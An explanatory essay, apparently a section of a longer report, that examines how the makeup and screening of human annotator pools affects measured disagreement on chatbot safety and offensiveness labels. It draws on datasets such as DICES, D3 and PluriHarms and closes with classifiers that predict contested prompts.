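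Given the low percentages, one reasonable objection is that an unbalanced pool might do little harm. If someone's race, gender, age and education predict so little about how they will label an item, a developer might get more from clearer instructions or extra labels than from recruiting a balanced pool.

But a trait can be useless for predicting individual labels and still change measured disagreement. Suppose a population has two equal groups, and 20 percent of the first and 40 percent of the second would reject a reply. The best guess for anyone in either group is "accept", so knowing the group doesn't improve the guess. Group membership explains less than 5 percent of the variance in labels. Yet pairwise disagreement is 0.42 in the population and only 0.32 in a pool drawn entirely from the first group.

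An average over many items can also hide large differences on a few. Suppose the developer has 100 replies. On 95, 20 percent of each group would reject the reply. On the other five, 10 percent of the first group and 70 percent of the second would reject it. An analysis that estimates one constant difference between the groups would find that group membership explains about 0.1 percent of the variance. The 95 replies have a pairwise disagreement of 0.32, both in the population and in a pool drawn from the first group. The other five have a pairwise disagreement of 0.48 in the population but only 0.18 in that pool, so the most contested replies would look like the least contested.

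Sap and colleagues found a similar pattern with real posts. The correlation between conservative politics and ratings of offensiveness was −0.37 for anti-Black posts, close to zero for posts in African American English and 0.17 for swearing. The average of the three is only about −0.07. The effect was also larger in a narrower set of posts. Among those that contained one reclaimed slur, the correlation between conservative politics and ratings of racism was 0.465, more than twice the same correlation for all posts in African American English. This was an additional analysis, so it deserves less weight than the main results.

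Goyal and colleagues' data are harder to interpret. Each specialised pool's average toxicity rating differed from the control pool's by a point or more on about 12 percent of comments. The pools' overall ratings were still similar because some of the specialised pools' ratings were higher and others lower, so the differences nearly cancelled out. Of the comments with these large differences, 71 percent mentioned an identity group, compared with about half of the comments on which the pools' averages were identical.

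With only five ratings per pool, some of these gaps must be due to chance. Suppose everyone chooses either "toxic" or "not toxic", two points apart on the scale, and both pools are drawn from people with the same mix of views. If those people are evenly split, the two averages will differ by a point or more 11 percent of the time. This falls to 8 percent if 30 percent of them would choose "toxic", and to 1 percent if 10 percent would. Chance could therefore explain much of the 12 percent, though probably not all of it, since many of the comments were mild. The 71 percent is also less striking than it seems, because the researchers chose two-thirds of the comments for their mentions of the two groups. Comparing two random halves of the control pool would better show how much disagreement is due to chance.

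PluriHarms offers the most direct test on chatbot prompts, and it gives the reply little support. Li and colleagues checked whether annotators' traits changed how strongly they reacted to particular features of a prompt. Several traits did. For example, white, straight and more liberal annotators gave more weight to child harm. But the largest coefficient was 0.036, which adds only about 0.14 standard deviations to the rating when the annotator is two standard deviations above average on the trait and the prompt is two above average on the feature. Prompt features alone explained 27 percent of the variance, and traits alone explained 2.3 percent. A model with both, plus the interactions between them, explained about 30 percent, so the interactions seem to have added about one percentage point at most.

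These interactions involve broad categories, however, so a large gap on two or three prompts would hardly affect them. Finding such a gap would require comparing groups on each prompt, and 100 annotators are too few to do this well. With two groups of 50, differences in rejection rates of less than about 20 percentage points are hard to distinguish from chance. Testing 150 prompts would also produce seven or eight differences that appear significant by chance alone.

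The evidence for large effects is therefore strongest where the annotator's trait and the text concern the same subject, as with racist beliefs and racist posts. It is still unclear whether many chatbot prompts divide people this way. A pool's makeup may still matter when its average effect is low, but the data don't justify assuming that every demographic imbalance hides contested prompts.

### Balanced pools with a narrow outlook

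Beliefs may predict labels better than demographics do because they are more closely related to the judgment an annotator has to make. Two women of the same race and age can disagree about whether racism is still a problem, and that disagreement directly affects how they read a post about Black doctors.

In Sap and colleagues' first study, scores for racist beliefs correlated at 0.70 with conservative politics, but only at −0.19 with being Black and −0.13 with being a woman. Politics therefore accounted for about half of the variance in racist beliefs, and race and gender together for about 5 percent. The other 95 percent was variation among people of the same race and gender.

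A developer could therefore match the country's proportions of men and women and of Black and white adults, and still recruit a pool in which nearly everyone thinks alike about racism. The risk is realistic because Mechanical Turk workers tend to be liberal, according to research cited by Sap and colleagues. Even though the team recruited for political diversity, 59 percent of the annotators in its first study were liberal and 29 percent conservative, and scores for racist beliefs clustered at the low end. Some creators of hate speech datasets had selected annotators for their liberal views. That may suit prescriptive labelling, but it removes much of the disagreement a developer needs in order to find contested prompts.

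The comparison between beliefs and demographics somewhat favours beliefs, because some attitude questions are very close to the labelling task. Someone who agrees that offensive language harms minorities has already partly answered the question of how offensive an anti-Black post is. The annotators in the first study also answered the attitude questions after rating the posts, so some may have tried to keep their answers consistent with their ratings. Political leaning is further from the task, and it was still much more strongly linked to ratings of the anti-Black posts than race or gender was, but that link was not significant in the second study.

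Psychological measures aren't always good predictors, either. PluriHarms included well-known questionnaires about moral concerns and life values, but these explained little of the disagreement, even combined with demographics. Some of the disagreement was systematic, since language models predicted an annotator's ratings better from that person's earlier ratings than from the group's averages. Questions about values may be too general to predict specific judgments about harm.

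Sap and colleagues recommend that dataset creators collect annotators' attitudes, perhaps with one question per scale, and publish them with the labels. The choice of questions is fairly clear for a dataset about racism. It is much harder when a developer's prompts range from smacking children to wolves, because a questionnaire about race would not show that nobody in the pool hunts.

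## Do homogeneous pools agree more than mixed ones?

Only some homogeneous pools agree more than mixed ones. In the best available data on chatbot conversations, people who share a race and gender agree, on average, about as much as people picked at random from the whole pool, though some of these groups agree more and others less. In a similar dataset of online comments, people from the same region agree slightly more than people from different regions.

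### Two datasets with many ratings per item

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes DICES-350, a set of safety ratings for 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into giving an unsafe answer. About 22 percent of the conversations concern race and 14 percent politics, though experts judged more than 40 percent of them benign. Annotators answered 16 questions about each conversation, on subjects such as harm, bias and misinformation. A single "yes" made an annotator's overall rating "unsafe". Just over 60 percent of the overall ratings were "safe", 33 percent "unsafe" and 6 percent "unsure".

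The researchers recruited annotators in the United States, aiming for equal numbers in 12 combinations of age and race, and kept 104 of them after a quality check. All 104 rated every conversation. There were 57 women and 47 men. Of the 104 annotators, 25 were White, 23 Black, 22 Latine (of Latin American origin), 21 Asian and 13 multiracial.

The second dataset, D3, comes from *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), in which 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight world regions rated how offensive they found English-language social media comments. Each person rated 35 of the 4,554 comments, plus five attention checks. At least three people from every region rated each comment, so every comment has at least 24 ratings, and the average is about 33.

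To measure agreement within a group, researchers need items that at least two of its members rated. The nine White men in DICES form 36 pairs, and every pair rated all 350 conversations, which gives 12,600 comparisons. If five randomly chosen annotators had rated each conversation instead, there would be only about 24 comparisons between White men. Because all the DICES annotators rated the same conversations, differences between groups can't come from one group getting harder conversations.

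Most datasets don't allow this kind of comparison. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, found that more than half of them (78) report nothing about their annotators' demographics. Only three report political leanings.

### How GRASP compares groups

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, developed a method for testing whether members of a group agree unusually often, and applied it to both datasets. For the White men in DICES, it works as follows:

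1. Compute Krippendorff's alpha among the nine White men. The result is 0.218.
2. Compute their agreement with everyone else. The formula is similar to alpha, but each pair consists of one White man and one person from outside the group. The result is 0.173.
3. Divide the first number by the second, which gives 1.26. A ratio above 1 means that members agree with each other more than with outsiders. High agreement inside the group wouldn't be enough to show this, because the items might be so clear that everyone agrees.
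4. Shuffle the demographic profiles among the 104 annotators, leaving their ratings unchanged, so that nine random people now count as the White men. Repeat the calculation for many shuffles and see how often a random group gives a more extreme result.

This last step is called a permutation test. It shuffles people rather than individual ratings, so it preserves each person's rating habits instead of treating their 350 ratings as independent.

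Prabhakaran and colleagues call a result significant if fewer than 5 percent of the shuffles are more extreme in the same direction. A result can be unusually high or low, so about 10 percent would count as significant by chance. The researchers also mark the results that remain significant after a correction for running many tests.

Alpha isn't reported for either pool as a whole, but we can estimate it by combining the agreement within and between groups. The estimate is about 0.17 for DICES and 0.11 for D3.

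### Race and gender in DICES

An asterisk in the table marks an alpha that is significant before the correction.

| Group | Annotators | Alpha within the group | Agreement with outsiders | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238* | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| White men | 9 | 0.218* | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213* | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| Latine men | 10 | 0.195 | 0.183 | 1.07 |
| Asian men | 12 | 0.193 | 0.188 | 1.02 |
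| Multiracial men | 9 | 0.190 | 0.182 | 1.04 |
| Black men | 7 | 0.139 | 0.167 | 0.83 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114* | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073* | 0.134 | 0.54 |
| Multiracial women | 4 | 0.041 | 0.131 | 0.31 |

A pool of White men would show more agreement, as measured by alpha, than the full pool, while a pool of White women or Asian women would show less. Asian women agreed with people outside their group almost twice as much as with each other. Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest that such groups contain subgroups whose members have more in common with people outside the group than with others in it. The label "Asian" covers people whose families come from very different countries, so a pool whose members give the same demographic answers can still hold a wide range of views about what is safe.

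The average of the groups' alphas, weighted by group size, is 0.171, nearly the same as the whole pool's alpha. Grouping people by race alone gives the same average. By alpha at least, mixing races and genders made almost no overall difference here, although Aroyo and colleagues write that a diverse pool disagrees much more. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) also reports that demographics did little to predict individual ratings in DICES.

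The results for particular groups are less certain than they may look in the table. Prabhakaran and colleagues tested 20 groups defined by age, gender, race, or race and gender together. Six had significant alphas, when chance alone would produce about two, but none of the six remained significant after the correction. The ratio of 1.26 for White men did. With only nine people in a group, each person belongs to 8 of the 36 pairs, so one unusual annotator can change the result a lot. There is fairly good evidence that some groups agree more than others, but not that another nine White men or Asian women would give similar figures.

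Checking one trait at a time can miss these differences. Alpha was 0.187 among all men and 0.160 among all women, and neither figure was significant. No age group stood out either. White men agreed with each other more than the pool's average and White women less, so grouping all White annotators together would have hidden the men's high agreement.

### Different measures give different answers

Prabhakaran and colleagues also calculated two measures of agreement that don't correct for chance. Plurality size is the share of a group that chose its most popular label, averaged over the conversations. Negentropy is the highest possible entropy minus the actual entropy, so a higher number means more agreement.

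| Group | Alpha | Plurality size | Negentropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latine | 0.215 | 0.716 | 0.467 |
| Black | 0.193 | 0.705 | 0.411 |
| Multiracial | 0.153 | 0.661 | 0.355 |
| Asian | 0.145 | 0.675 | 0.368 |
| White | 0.145 | 0.744 | 0.498 |

Latine annotators agreed most by alpha. White annotators agreed most by the other two measures, although they tied for last by alpha.

The difference arises because some groups use one label much more often than the other. White men chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly 3 to 1, compared with less than 2 to 1 in the whole pool. Two people who call most conversations safe will often give the same label, even if they object to completely different conversations. Alpha discounts this agreement, while plurality size and negentropy count it in full.

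A rough calculation, leaving out the "unsure" ratings, separates the effect of White men's greater use of "safe" from that of their higher alpha. White men favour "safe" by 3 to 1, and two people who each called 75 percent of conversations safe at random would disagree 37.5 percent of the time. With their alpha of 0.218, White men disagree about 29 percent of the time, compared with about 38 percent for the whole pool. If they had the whole pool's alpha but still favoured "safe" by 3 to 1, they would disagree about 31 percent of the time. So roughly four-fifths of the drop from 38 to 29 percent comes from their greater use of "safe", and a fifth from their higher alpha.

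The uncorrected measures are more relevant to a developer looking for contested prompts, because if almost everyone in the pool calls almost everything safe, most prompts will look settled whether alpha is high or low. White men scored higher than random groups on both uncorrected measures, and these results held after the correction. Asian women scored lower on both, and on alpha, but only before the correction. Each group has nine people, so we can compare them directly. On average, 7.5 White men chose their group's most popular label, compared with 5.7 Asian women. White women had a low alpha but weren't unusual on the other two measures.

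Groups of different sizes are harder to compare because small groups automatically score higher on these two measures; a group of one always agrees completely. Negentropy was higher for the seven Black men (0.502) than for the 16 Black women (0.441), but the men's score was low for a group of seven and the women's was high for a group of 16. Group size can't explain why White annotators as a whole scored highest, since they were the largest racial group.

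White annotators' majority view also differed more often from everyone else's. For every conversation, Prabhakaran and colleagues compared each group's most popular label with the most popular label among all other annotators, correcting for chance. Agreement was 0.80 between men and women, 0.75 between Latine annotators and everyone else, and only 0.55 between White annotators and everyone else. The result for White annotators held after the correction. A developer who recruited only White annotators would therefore see less disagreement and more often end up with a label that most other annotators rejected.

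### Pools from one world region

For D3, Prabhakaran and colleagues counted a comment as offensive if an annotator rated it 3 or higher on a 1-to-5 scale. Here two asterisks mark an alpha that is significant after the correction, and one asterisk marks an alpha that is significant only before it.

| Region | Alpha within the region | Agreement with outsiders | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 0.143** | 0.110 | 1.31 |
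| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.142** | 0.104 | 1.36 |
| Western Europe | 0.135** | 0.111 | 1.22 |
| Arab countries | 0.133** | 0.113 | 1.17 |
| Latin America | 0.129** | 0.112 | 1.15 |
| Oceania | 0.118 | 0.103 | 1.15 |
| Indian cultural sphere | 0.103 | 0.099 | 1.04 |
| Sinosphere (China and culturally related countries) | 0.087* | 0.087 | 1.00 |

The expectation that homogeneous pools agree more fits these results better than it fits the DICES results. Alpha was above the whole-pool estimate of 0.11 in six of the eight regions and averaged 0.124 across all eight. People in the Sinosphere agreed with each other less than a random group would, so a pool from there would look slightly more divided than the full pool by this measure.

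However, the effect is small. If the proportion of "offensive" labels stayed the same, raising alpha from the whole pool's level to North America's would reduce the share of disagreeing pairs by less than two percentage points. This is an average over thousands of comments, so the change could be much larger for a few of them.

The effect is small even though Davani and colleagues found statistically significant differences in average ratings between 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. With thousands of participants, even modest gaps are significant, and the highest average, in the Arab countries, was only 0.39 points above the lowest on a five-point scale. Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5 percent of the variance in ratings, compared with 2.9 percent for countries and 0.7 percent for regions, so most of the variety in people's reactions is already present within a single country.

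The study's design may have made the regions look more alike than they are. All the participants reported reading and writing English well, which sets many of them apart from their neighbours. The choice of comments could have had a similar effect. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) drew half the comments in *D3CODE* from those likely to cause disagreement, judging by the average toxicity scores in the original datasets. A comment that all the original annotators found harmless had little chance of entering that half, even if people in another region would have found it offensive.

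The Sinosphere result is also hard to interpret because participants in China gave much lower ratings than those elsewhere. More than two-thirds of the participants in China were between 30 and 50 years old, and Davani and colleagues say the low ratings could reflect local norms or the particular people they recruited.

Choosing a narrower group within a region didn't always raise agreement. Alpha was 0.177 among Western Europeans aged 18 to 30, the highest figure in D3 that remained significant after the correction. But it was 0.063 for the same age group in the Indian cultural sphere, below the 0.103 for that region as a whole.

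The largest ratios came from very small groups. The 104 people over 50 in the Sinosphere agreed with each other 2.2 times as much as with outsiders, as did the 41 people who identified as neither men nor women. If 104 people rate 35 comments each, they produce 3,640 ratings, less than one for each of the 4,554 comments, so their agreement depends only on the comments that two or more of them happened to rate.

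GRASP uses the highest ratio in a category, such as age or region, to suggest which kinds of diversity a developer should prioritise. Small groups produce erratic ratios, so this rule tends to favour categories that contain small groups. A developer who follows it could spend a recruitment budget on differences that a larger sample would not confirm.

### Changing the annotators between batches

Agreement can also change considerably when a project replaces just one or two annotators. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, asked five annotators to decide whether tweets about COVID-19 and immigration contained an enthymeme, an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion. Different trios labelled seven batches of about 185 tweets each.

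| Trio | Alpha in each batch |
|---|---|
| Annotators 1, 2 and 3 | 0.75, 0.69 |
| Annotators 2, 3 and 4 | 0.54, 0.38, 0.32 |
| Annotators 3, 4 and 5 | 0.28, 0.22 |

Pastor and Oostdijk attribute most of this variation to the mix of annotators rather than the tweets. The best evidence is another 186 tweets that all five people labelled, on which Annotators 1, 2 and 3 agreed closely, while Annotators 4 and 5 agreed less with the rest. But alpha for the middle trio ranged from 0.32 to 0.54 even though its members stayed the same, so something else must have mattered too. The tweets may have varied in difficulty, or the annotators may have been tired, since they reported that their work got worse after about two hours a day.

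The two measures also conflict for the middle trio. Its pairs gave the same label more often in the batch with the lower alpha (75 percent, alpha 0.32) than in the batch with the higher alpha (73 percent, alpha 0.38).

The study doesn't link the annotators' habits to any demographic trait, and spotting an unstated premise depends mainly on interpretation. The study is better evidence that the choice of individuals matters in a tiny pool than that similar people agree.

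A mixed pool can also have low overall agreement because it contains several groups that each agree internally. *CrowdWorkSheets* gives a hypothetical example in which agreement across all the annotators of 20,000 tweets is low (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.25), but many demographic groups agree among themselves and differ from the majority.

*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) uses real labels. When annotators judged whether texts expressed disgust, 27 out of 82 had very low agreement with the majority label (a kappa below 0.3). We can't tell from this whether the 27 share a view that the majority vote hides or disagree just as much with one another.

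### How many items would change status?

No published study seems to have divided one dataset into differently composed annotator pools and counted how many prompts switch between settled and contested, which is what a developer would most like to know. *Everyone's Voice Matters* (2023) comes close. It describes a model that uses annotators' demographics to help predict disagreement, and proposes simulating highly diverse pools to find the most controversial texts. But the model only predicts the disagreement in those pools, so the result can't show how real people's labels would change.

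DICES has enough ratings per conversation to test whether homogeneous pools agree more than mixed ones. Aroyo and colleagues point out that researchers can draw smaller samples from these ratings to see what panels of the usual size would find. For each conversation, researchers could repeatedly draw three panels, one of four White men, one of four Asian women and one of four people from the full pool, and count how often each kind of panel was unanimous.

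Until someone does this, we can make a rough estimate from the published figures. We leave out the "unsure" ratings and assume that the share of people who call a conversation unsafe follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve for proportions, fitted to each group's alpha and mix of labels. We also assume that Asian women use the two labels in the same proportions as the full pool. Under these assumptions, four people from the full pool would be unanimous on about 115 of the 350 conversations, four White men on about 165, and four Asian women on about 85.

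By this estimate, a developer who counts a conversation as settled when the panel is unanimous would find about 50 more settled conversations with the White men than with the full pool, and about 30 fewer with the Asian women. These figures are uncertain because the two groups have only nine members each. They are also net differences, so the number of conversations that switch between settled and contested, in either direction, could be larger.

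## Is the disagreement that a mixed pool adds real or noise?

The added disagreement can be real or noise, and a single round of labels rarely shows which. When a developer recruits more widely and disagreement rises, the new annotators may hold different values, but some may be clicking without reading, misunderstanding the question or struggling with the language. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement on subjective tasks as generally informative but warns against assuming that all of it is.

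Noise alone can make a settled prompt look contested. Suppose everyone who reads the reply "water boils at 100 °C at sea level" accepts it, but 20 percent of the pool clicks at random without reading. Half of those clicks are rejections, so 10 percent of the pool rejects the reply and pairwise disagreement is 0.18. That is higher than the 0.16 for hunting in the pool of 95 percent townspeople.

Random clicking leaves a recognisable pattern, though. If a share c of the pool clicks at random on every prompt, the gap between each prompt's pairwise disagreement and the maximum of 0.5 is multiplied by (1 − c)². With c at 0.2, disagreement in the country as a whole rises from 0.40 to 0.44 on the hunting reply and from 0.32 to 0.38 on the affair. Random clicking affects every subject but keeps the prompts in the same order, whereas leaving out villagers reversed the order.

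But careless annotators don't always click at random. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) found that most spammers' labels were distributed similarly to those of good annotators, and that the spammers researchers could reliably identify tended to follow a fixed pattern. Annotators who always click "accept" can hide disagreement. If they made up 20 percent of the pool, disagreement on the hunting reply would fall from 0.40 to 0.34.

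### Asking the same people again

Suppose 20 of 100 annotators reject a reply, and the developer asks all 100 again a few weeks later. If the 20 firmly oppose the reply, nearly all of them will reject it again. If they were clicking at random, about half will. If the reply is so unclear that everyone had a one-in-five chance of rejecting it, only about four of the 20 will reject it again, and about 16 of the other 80 will now reject it.

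Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, had 16 people in the United States label the same items twice, two weeks apart. They chose 50 items that earlier annotators had disagreed on from each of four tasks, including spotting offensive language. People repeated their own label 74.2 percent of the time, while two different people gave the same label 66.7 percent of the time.

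We can use these figures to estimate roughly how much of the disagreement was stable by treating each person as a group of one and applying the same split into within-group and between-group disagreement. People disagreed with themselves 25.8 percent of the time and with each other 33.3 percent of the time. The difference of 7.5 points, a little under a quarter of the total, comes from lasting differences between people. For offensive language, the share is about a fifth. These shares may be too high, because anyone who remembered their first answer would have looked more stable than they were.

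A few bad annotators can't explain this result. All 16 had perfect approval records on the recruitment site, and their self-agreement rates ranged only from 67.5 to 81.5 percent.

Abercrombie and colleagues propose combining the two kinds of agreement. If people disagree with each other but stick to their own answers, the item is probably subjective. If they also change their own answers, it is probably ambiguous, difficult or badly labelled. This rule classed 18 percent of the offensive-language items as subjective and put 30 percent in the ambiguous category. To validate the rule, the researchers had two experts classify the items by hand, but found no significant relationship between the experts' categories and the agreement rates. However, the experts hardly agreed with each other on some tasks, with a kappa of 0.02 on one of them, so the test provides little evidence about whether the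 rule works.

Disagreement can also fade when annotators score the same texts again. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), no two annotators' initial scores for 250 texts correlated above 0.24. When two of the annotators rescored the texts, their new scores correlated at 0.68 with each other, higher than the correlation between either annotator's own old and new scores. Much of their initial disagreement was therefore unstable, perhaps because they had not yet decided how to interpret the task.

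Few projects check whether annotators agree with themselves. Abercrombie and colleagues found that only 56 of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers reported repeat labels. Very few of the people interviewed for *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) had measured this self-agreement.

### Consistency across similar prompts

Preference datasets seldom contain repeated items, so Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked at how the same person rated similar items. Besides carelessness, they were concerned about ratings that don't reflect a settled opinion. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and later work showed that people often form a view on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

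Ghafouri and colleagues used the harm ratings in PluriHarms, which run from 0 to 100. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm, and the researchers kept only the themes on which all three agreed. For each annotator and each theme with at least five prompts, they computed:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme / average variance of equally many of that annotator's ratings picked at random

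If someone's ratings of privacy prompts have a variance of 600, and their ratings of equally large random sets of prompts have an average variance of 800, the ratio is 0.75. A ratio near 1 means the theme makes little or no difference to how much the person's ratings vary.

Most annotators were more consistent than this random baseline. If annotators' average ratios follow a bell curve, the published test statistic implies that more than 90 percent of them were below 1. The ratios also varied continuously, so there was no separate cluster of bad annotators for a developer to remove. Annotators' demographics, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation.

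This counts against the idea that a minority of careless workers produces the disagreement. But the baseline is easy to beat, and Ghafouri and colleagues draw sceptical conclusions from their other results. They chose three pairs of prompts that they judged to be the same request in different words. In 16.7 percent of comparisons, an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to one request about sabotaging a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to the other version. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, one annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

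The inconsistency did not cancel out, because annotators with below-median ratios gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the rest. The correlation between a person's ratio and average harm rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. They conclude that developers often train chatbots on noise as if it were human values. They also argue that inattention does not fully explain the inconsistencies, because these persisted among people who passed attention checks.

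The headline figure of 18.6 percent may combine two results from a simulation with panels of five, described in the paper's appendix. Drawing the panels only from the more consistent half of the annotators changed 17 majority verdicts, or 11 percent of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms. Drawing them only from the less consistent half changed another 11, for a total of 28, or 18.7 percent. Some verdicts would also change between two random halves, especially on prompts with ratings near the cut-off.

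A high ratio can also reflect sensible distinctions rather than noise, because prompts on one theme can differ greatly in harm. Someone who rates a mild privacy question at 10 and a stalking request at 90 gets a high ratio, while someone who rates everything about privacy at 80 gets a ratio of zero. This may be one reason strict annotators looked more consistent. A developer who filtered by this ratio would mostly remove permissive people, and checking the pool's demographics afterwards probably wouldn't reveal the change.

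The repeated ratings in PRISM are stronger evidence of instability, but they provide little evidence about contested prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a person's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 25 of these to the person having no opinion, and all 25 involved small talk or factual questions. Only four of the 44 cases concerned value-laden content. In one, an annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Someone could reasonably see that answer as balanced or as evasive.

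### Who dissents, and why

Random clicking also can't explain dissent that comes mainly from one group or concerns one subject. If villagers reject the hunting reply but answer like everyone else about boiling water, they are evidently reading the questions.

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) builds this idea into a statistical model. The model assumes that each group has its own correct label for every item, and that each annotator gives the group's label with some probability and otherwise follows a personal spamming habit. The researchers tested it on simulated data with 150 annotators, split 80–20 between a majority and a minority, and five labels per item. Its estimates of each annotator's reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a standard model that assumes one correct label for everybody.

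The method needs more labels per item when the minority is smaller. When the minority made up 30 percent of the pool, five labels per item were enough to recover its view with 92 percent accuracy. When it made up 10 percent, more than 15 were needed. On real data, the method helped train better models of politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness. The simulation also suits the model, because all sincere members of a group agree. A villager who sincerely opposes hunting would look like a spammer among villagers who support it.

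Dissent can also cluster for reasons other than values. People who learned English in the same country may all misread the same idiom. They would probably misread it again two weeks later, so consistency tests can't detect the error. Aroyo and colleagues reduced this risk in DICES by first asking whether each conversation was comprehensible and on a familiar topic, and by offering "unsure" as an answer to the safety questions.

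Asking annotators for their reasons gives more direct evidence. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labeled whether one sentence follows from another for 500 items and explained their labels. They then judged whether their own and each other's explanations made sense, which exposed many errors that had looked like legitimate variation. The method needs adapting for questions about values. An annotator who withdraws their own explanation after rereading it has probably made a mistake, but four townspeople who reject a villager's reason for hunting may simply disagree with it.

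### How screening can create consensus

Developers usually remove careless annotators before analysing the labels. The simplest check is an instruction to choose a particular answer, which works the same way whatever the annotator's values. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) points out that such checks are easy to recognise, so a poor annotator can pass them and still do the real task badly. Some projects therefore also check whether people give the expected answers.

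The example in *CrowdWorkSheets* combines these approaches. Each batch of 40 questions included one attention check, two repeated questions and two tweets on which the researchers expected no disagreement. They discarded any batch with at least two failures, which removed 12 percent of the data. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) took some of its checks from posts on which annotators in every country had agreed, and kept only people who passed every check. Those posts were a cautious choice, but using them as checks meant that the dataset excluded anyone who later disagreed about them.

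Other projects remove people for low agreement in general. *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019) used each annotator's average kappa with the others to decide whose labels to ignore. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of German comments about immigration, excluded one candidate who passed the attention checks but agreed too little with the others (an average kappa of 0.13) on whether comments portrayed immigrants negatively. The low agreement could mean that the candidate was guessing or that they had a different idea of what counts as negative.

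A small example shows how much disagreement such a rule can remove. Suppose a pool has 70 townspeople, 20 villagers and 10 people who click at random, and everyone labels 50 replies. Townspeople favour accepting all 50, while villagers favour rejecting the ten that concern rural life. Both groups click the wrong label 5 percent of the time. The developer drops anyone who matches the majority label on fewer than 80 percent of the replies.

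The rule removes the random clickers and almost no townspeople. But it also removes about 15 of the 20 villagers, because it requires an annotator to match the majority on at least 40 of the 50 replies, and villagers match it on only 38.5 on average. The table shows pairwise disagreement.

| Pool | Ten rural replies | Other 40 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Without the random clickers | 0.38 | 0.10 |
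| After the agreement rule | 0.20 | 0.09 |

On the 40 ordinary replies, the rule does what the developer wants. On the rural replies, it halves the disagreement, and nearly all the disagreement it removes is sincere. A cut-off of 70 percent would have caught nearly all the random clickers and kept nearly all the villagers, but the developer can't know this without knowing how often villagers differ from the majority. Someone who clicked "accept" 50 times without reading would match the majority perfectly and pass either cut-off.

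*Balancing Quality and Variation* tested MACE, agreement scores and another common filter on fairly subjective tasks and found similar problems. With most of these filters, removing more annotators narrowed the range of opinions without identifying spammers any more accurately.

The DICES rules depend much less on how other annotators labeled the conversations. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of their 123 annotators for low-quality work, such as spending suspiciously little time compared with other annotators or giving every conversation the same label. An annotator could disagree with the majority on most conversations and still pass both tests. The rules could still exclude a very fast reader, or the rare person who sincerely considers all 350 conversations safe. The published dataset includes the removed annotators' ratings, so other researchers can check how much removing them changed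 the disagreement.

### Which disagreement should count

Disagreement should count towards contestedness when people on both sides understood the prompt, would answer the same way again and based their answers on conflicting values or beliefs. It doesn't have to be between groups, since two villagers can disagree about hunting as sincerely as a villager and a townsperson.

Random clicks, misreadings and arbitrary scores for "Hello" shouldn't count as real disagreement. People who are torn, like the annotator who rated the answer about Kanye West, are harder to classify. Someone can switch between two defensible views without being careless, but that isn't a lasting disagreement with other people. A developer could record how many people changed their answer separately from how many disagreed both times, and avoid calling a prompt settled just because most of the dissenters changed their answer.

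Some of this evidence is cheap to collect, since Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5 percent of items adds about 5 percent to the cost of labelling. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, which is enough to identify people who answer erratically but not to show whether a particular prompt is contested. To show that, the developer has to ask people about the same prompt again and collect at least a few reasons for their answers. The second round should include people who accepted the reply as well as those who rejected it, because some dissenters will switch by chance alone.

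If the developer can't afford a second round, it is safer to leave unexplained dissent in the data and send the prompt to more people, because deleting the dissent could remove the only villagers in the pool. If the dissent turns out to be noise, the developer will have wasted a few labels.

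## What do contestedness classifiers learn from a skewed pool?

A contestedness classifier is a model that predicts, from the text alone, whether annotators would disagree about a prompt. Developers want one because they can't afford to have dozens of people label every prompt. They collect several labels on some prompts, train the classifier on how much those labels differ, and use it to classify the rest. If the pool is mostly townspeople, with hardly any villagers, the classifier learns which prompts divide townspeople.

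### Building a classifier from preference labels

Zhang and colleagues built such classifiers from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. MultiPref had 189 annotators from Prolific, a site for recruiting research participants. HelpSteer2 had about 1,000 annotators in the United States, recruited through the data company Scale AI. The classifiers had to find only the diverging pairs on which some annotators significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other. These made up 11 percent of MultiPref and 15 percent of HelpSteer2.

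An ordinary reward model gives each response a single score, which is little help here. Two responses can get similar scores because everyone finds them equally good, or because half the annotators strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a model to predict two numbers for each response, a mean μ and a variance σ². An annotator's preference between responses A and B then depends on the difference between two random scores:

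r_A − r_B ~ Normal(μ_A − μ_B, σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)

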